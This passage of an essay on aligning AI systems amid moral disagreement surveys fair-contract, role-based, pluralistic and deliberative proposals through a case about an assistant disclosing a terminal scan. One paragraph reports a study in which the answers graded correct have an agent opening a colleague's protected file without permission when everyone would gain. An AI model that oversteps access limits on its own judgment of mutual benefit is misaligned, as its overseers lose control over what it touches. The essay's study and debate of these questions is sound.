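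Levine and colleagues describe an agreement that self-interested people join because each of them gains. This is closer to what Habermas calls a *Vereinbarung* than to an agreement that rests on reasons. They say much of their framework would still apply with a different ideal, such as a rule nobody could reasonably reject. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin, two of Levine's co-authors, suggest a version centred on impartial deliberation. That would remove the advantage of the status quo, but the system would then have to predict which reasons would convince people, as well as what they would gain.

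Levine and colleagues also tested whether language models can adjust their effort. They wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as having to decide whether to open a colleague's protected file when it can't contact the colleague. The usual rule gave the right answer in the easy cases, but in the hard ones everyone would gain if the agent broke it. Models told to follow rules did poorly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate a bargain were nearly always right but wrote the most text, and those told to choose a method first fell in between.

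The researchers chose the correct answers themselves based on mutual benefit, so a method that looks for mutual benefit was likely to score well. The test doesn't show whether a real colleague would have agreed. A model that decides what the grandfather "would have accepted" could similarly be wrong about him.

### Fair claims and suitable roles

Gabriel and Google's Geoff Keeling later described alignment as "the fair treatment of claims". According to the summary in PhilPeople's *Geoff Keeling*, they consider two common aims incomplete: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel, 2025) argues that developers should instead align AI with principles that come from fair processes. The principles can vary with context, and the process must meet a standard of public justification.

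On this view, a hospital defending "Family" would have to show that the rule came from a process that treated the claims of the mother, the widower and the grandfather fairly. Showing that the assistant did what the hospital intended wouldn't be enough. A hospital in Seoul and an app for the general public might arrive at different rules, but people would still have to agree on which processes are fair and who can have a claim. If only individuals can, the grandfather's belief that his family has a claim is excluded before the process begins.

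Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose fitting the norms to the role each system plays. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest that such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what its user wants and recognise that some choices have no clear best answer. It would help the user make an informed decision without trying to control their life, and it might refuse to harm other people on the user's behalf.

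For an assistant that serves one patient, this ideal supports "Ask". But a family that shares an assistant might expect it to behave like an old family doctor who speaks to the eldest son first. The description of the role then includes the disputed norm, and the grandfather questions the part of the ideal that calls for respecting an individual's choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have the final description, which they think society will have to decide collectively.

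### One model, many answers

A single model could also respond in more than one way. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues, as summarised by Vishwarupe and colleagues, distinguished three kinds of pluralistic alignment. An "Overton" model covers the range of reasonable views, a "steerable" model adapts to a chosen set of values, and a "distributional" model gives answers in proportion to how common each view is in a population.

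A son deciding whether to tell his father about a scan could learn a lot from an Overton answer, which makes the best case for each rule. Giving the father the same answer wouldn't be safe, because explaining the arguments for and against telling him he is dying would reveal that he is. A steerable assistant could follow "Tell" for the mother and "Family" for the grandfather, provided that somebody had decided who may choose the setting. A distributional assistant that copied the overall result of the Los Angeles survey would tell just over half of dying patients their prognosis, whatever each patient wanted. Each approach could introduce bias before the model writes anything, through the choice of which views are reasonable, whose values steer the model, or which population it copies.

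Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use "thick models of value", which would separate people's values from passing tastes, addictions and the effects of outside pressure. They compare these models to grammar, which constrains language without determining what people say. A thick model would limit what can count as a value but leave open which values a person or community should hold.

Such a model wouldn't choose between "Tell", "Family" and "Ask", but it could distinguish the grandfather's sense of duty from a hospital's wish to save staff time. The filter is the difficult part, because people with different ideas of family will interpret the same behaviour differently. A woman who leaves every medical decision to her sons may be living by her values or giving in to pressure, and the filter's designer will have to choose one interpretation.

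### Reasons to accept an answer you think is wrong

In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that either of two things could give people good reason to accept an AI system's decision they disagree with. People might have evidence that the system is likely to be morally right, and defer to it as they defer to a surgeon, or they might regard the decision as democratically legitimate, and accept it as they accept the result of an election they lost. They argue that crowdsourced moral judgements, RLHF and written constitutions provide neither reason.

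They are most concerned about decisions AI makes on a large scale. Some human drivers protect their passengers at the expense of pedestrians and others don't, so the risk to pedestrians is partly random. If every self-driving car protected its passengers this way, pedestrians would bear that risk systematically. Families and doctors handle bad news in different ways, and a widely used assistant could replace them all with one policy.

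Schuster and Kilov use an early program called MedEthEx to show why moral expertise is hard to automate. A medical ethicist trained it by judging cases, such as a patient refusing treatment, and it learned to predict that ethicist's advice. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. When dermatologists disagree about a mole, they can order a biopsy, but a developer has no comparable test to determine which ethicist is right.

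Crowdsourcing is meant to avoid the problem by polling many people. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority of independent voters is more likely to be right than any one of them if each is right more than half the time. With 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. A shared outlook can push everyone below half on the disputed cases, and it also makes their errors less independent. Polling more American physicians in 1961 about whether to tell patients they had cancer wouldn't have helped, because they would have voted overwhelmingly against it.

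The political reason fails on different grounds. Schuster and Kilov argue that public input alone does not make an AI system's decisions legitimate, which fits how little power developers have so far given up. Their criticism doesn't rule out a public body that deliberates and makes binding decisions. They accept that if people could agree on fair procedures for alignment, those procedures could give them a political reason to accept results they think are wrong. A company whose users live under dozens of governments would struggle to get such agreement.

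Schuster and Kilov also limit whose disagreement counts. They call a disagreement reasonable if the opposing views are coherent and compatible with basic liberal values, such as individual rights and tolerance. The grandfather's view probably qualifies if he wants "Family" only for himself, but it may not if he wants it for every patient, because the rule would then override the mother. Any standard has to exclude some views, such as a belief that some people may own others. But a developer who used this one would rely on liberal values to decide who is owed a reason, and would have to defend that choice to the people it excludes.

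### A few norms for everyone

Several of these proposals suggest a layered answer, in which a few norms bind every assistant and users or communities decide the rest. Gabriel discusses a version by Prasad, in which the rules that set an AI system's fundamental goals need stronger endorsement than the rules for carrying out small tasks. Levine and colleagues want personal assistants to be "reasonably steerable", following a user's values without severely or permanently harming anyone else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when a system hardly affects anyone but its user, people who disagree can each run their own. Disagreement becomes dangerous when a system does serious harm to others.

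For grave news, the shared layer might contain one norm, that the assistant never tells a patient who asks about a bad scan that it was clear. People could then choose between "Tell", "Ask" and a version of "Family" in which the assistant keeps quiet without lying. The mother and the grandfather could both accept the ban on lying without agreeing about what makes a good death. If the developer misjudged one of the optional norms, the mistake would affect the people who chose it rather than every patient.

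Even this norm needs the kind of interpretation Razeghi describes. After a bad scan, an assistant can truthfully tell the patient, "Your son has the results and would like to talk to you." If the patient replies, "So it's nothing serious?", the assistant has to decide whether changing the subject counts as a lie.

The harder problem is who chooses in the upper layer. If each patient chooses, the developer has in effect adopted "Ask". If relatives choose, the developer has given them the power they have under "Family". If the hospital chooses, patients get whatever its managers prefer. The developer therefore can't stay neutral between the three rules by leaving the matter open, because each way of doing so favours someone.

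Letting each community decide is also difficult because people belong to several communities at once. A Korean American woman in Los Angeles may find that her church, family and hospital have different customs. The survey there also found no single Korean American view that a rule could follow.

A right to opt out would protect people who disagree with their own community. But the grandfather's wife can use that right only if she knows about it, and an assistant that explains it to her comes close to asking her how much she wants to know.

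### Should deliberation draw the line?

People can disagree about where to draw the line between the layers, just as they can about Habermas's line between moral and ethical questions. For example, people who agree that some matters belong to families may still disagree about whether a dying woman's prognosis is one of them.

There is a good case for deliberating about where to draw the line. A line drawn by topic can hide a harm by classing it as private. In *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, Fraser recalls that feminists were once in the minority in thinking that domestic violence was a matter of common concern, and had to argue for this view in public. A developer that classed medical news as "family matters" could similarly keep wives' and mothers' complaints off the agenda. The people who would lose protection are well placed to notice this, so they should have a say before the developer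 decides.

What counts as a shared norm also has to be able to change. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since people in the past accepted serious injustices. He also cites Henry Shue's argument that human rights protect people from "standard threats", which can change over time. Before software could read medical scans, for example, nobody needed protection from learning on a phone, alone, that they were dying.

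One argument against letting deliberation decide where the line falls is that some protections have to be in place before anyone deliberates. The mother shouldn't have to persuade the panel that she may speak, or that her hospital may not punish her for it. A panel with power over the shared layer might also remove protections from people who are not in the room. The developer can partly address this by fixing in advance the rights that a fair discussion requires. But those rights cover speaking and taking part, and don't determine what an assistant should do with a scan.

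A follower of Rawls might worry that deliberation will undo an agreement that already works. The mother and the grandfather both oppose lying, but if the panel makes them explain why, he may say that silence can be merciful, she may call it another kind of lie, and they may end up disagreeing more. But the assistant would have faced that difference anyway with its first frightened patient. The panel could identify it by asking what the norm requires in particular cases, without asking anyone to defend their religion.

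The grandfather's objection to "Ask" also applies to the layers, because a menu that lists his obligations alongside other options presents them as something he chooses. Deliberation can't remove this objection, but it lets him raise it before the developer builds the menu.

These arguments favour giving deliberation a large part in deciding which matters need a shared norm. The panel would look at whom a choice binds, much as Forst does, instead of sorting topics into public and private. For each matter that the developer proposes to leave open, the panel would ask who bears the loss if someone else chooses badly, and whether the person bearing it could refuse. A son who sets his mother's assistant to "Family" is choosing for her, so the setting needs a norm that she could accept too.

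The panel would then have to decide when one adult may choose the "Family" setting for another and what evidence of that person's wishes the assistant should have, which is a narrower question than whether the setting is right. The mother and the grandfather could still disagree about a woman who told her son years ago, "You deal with the doctors," but now asks the assistant, "What did my scan show?"
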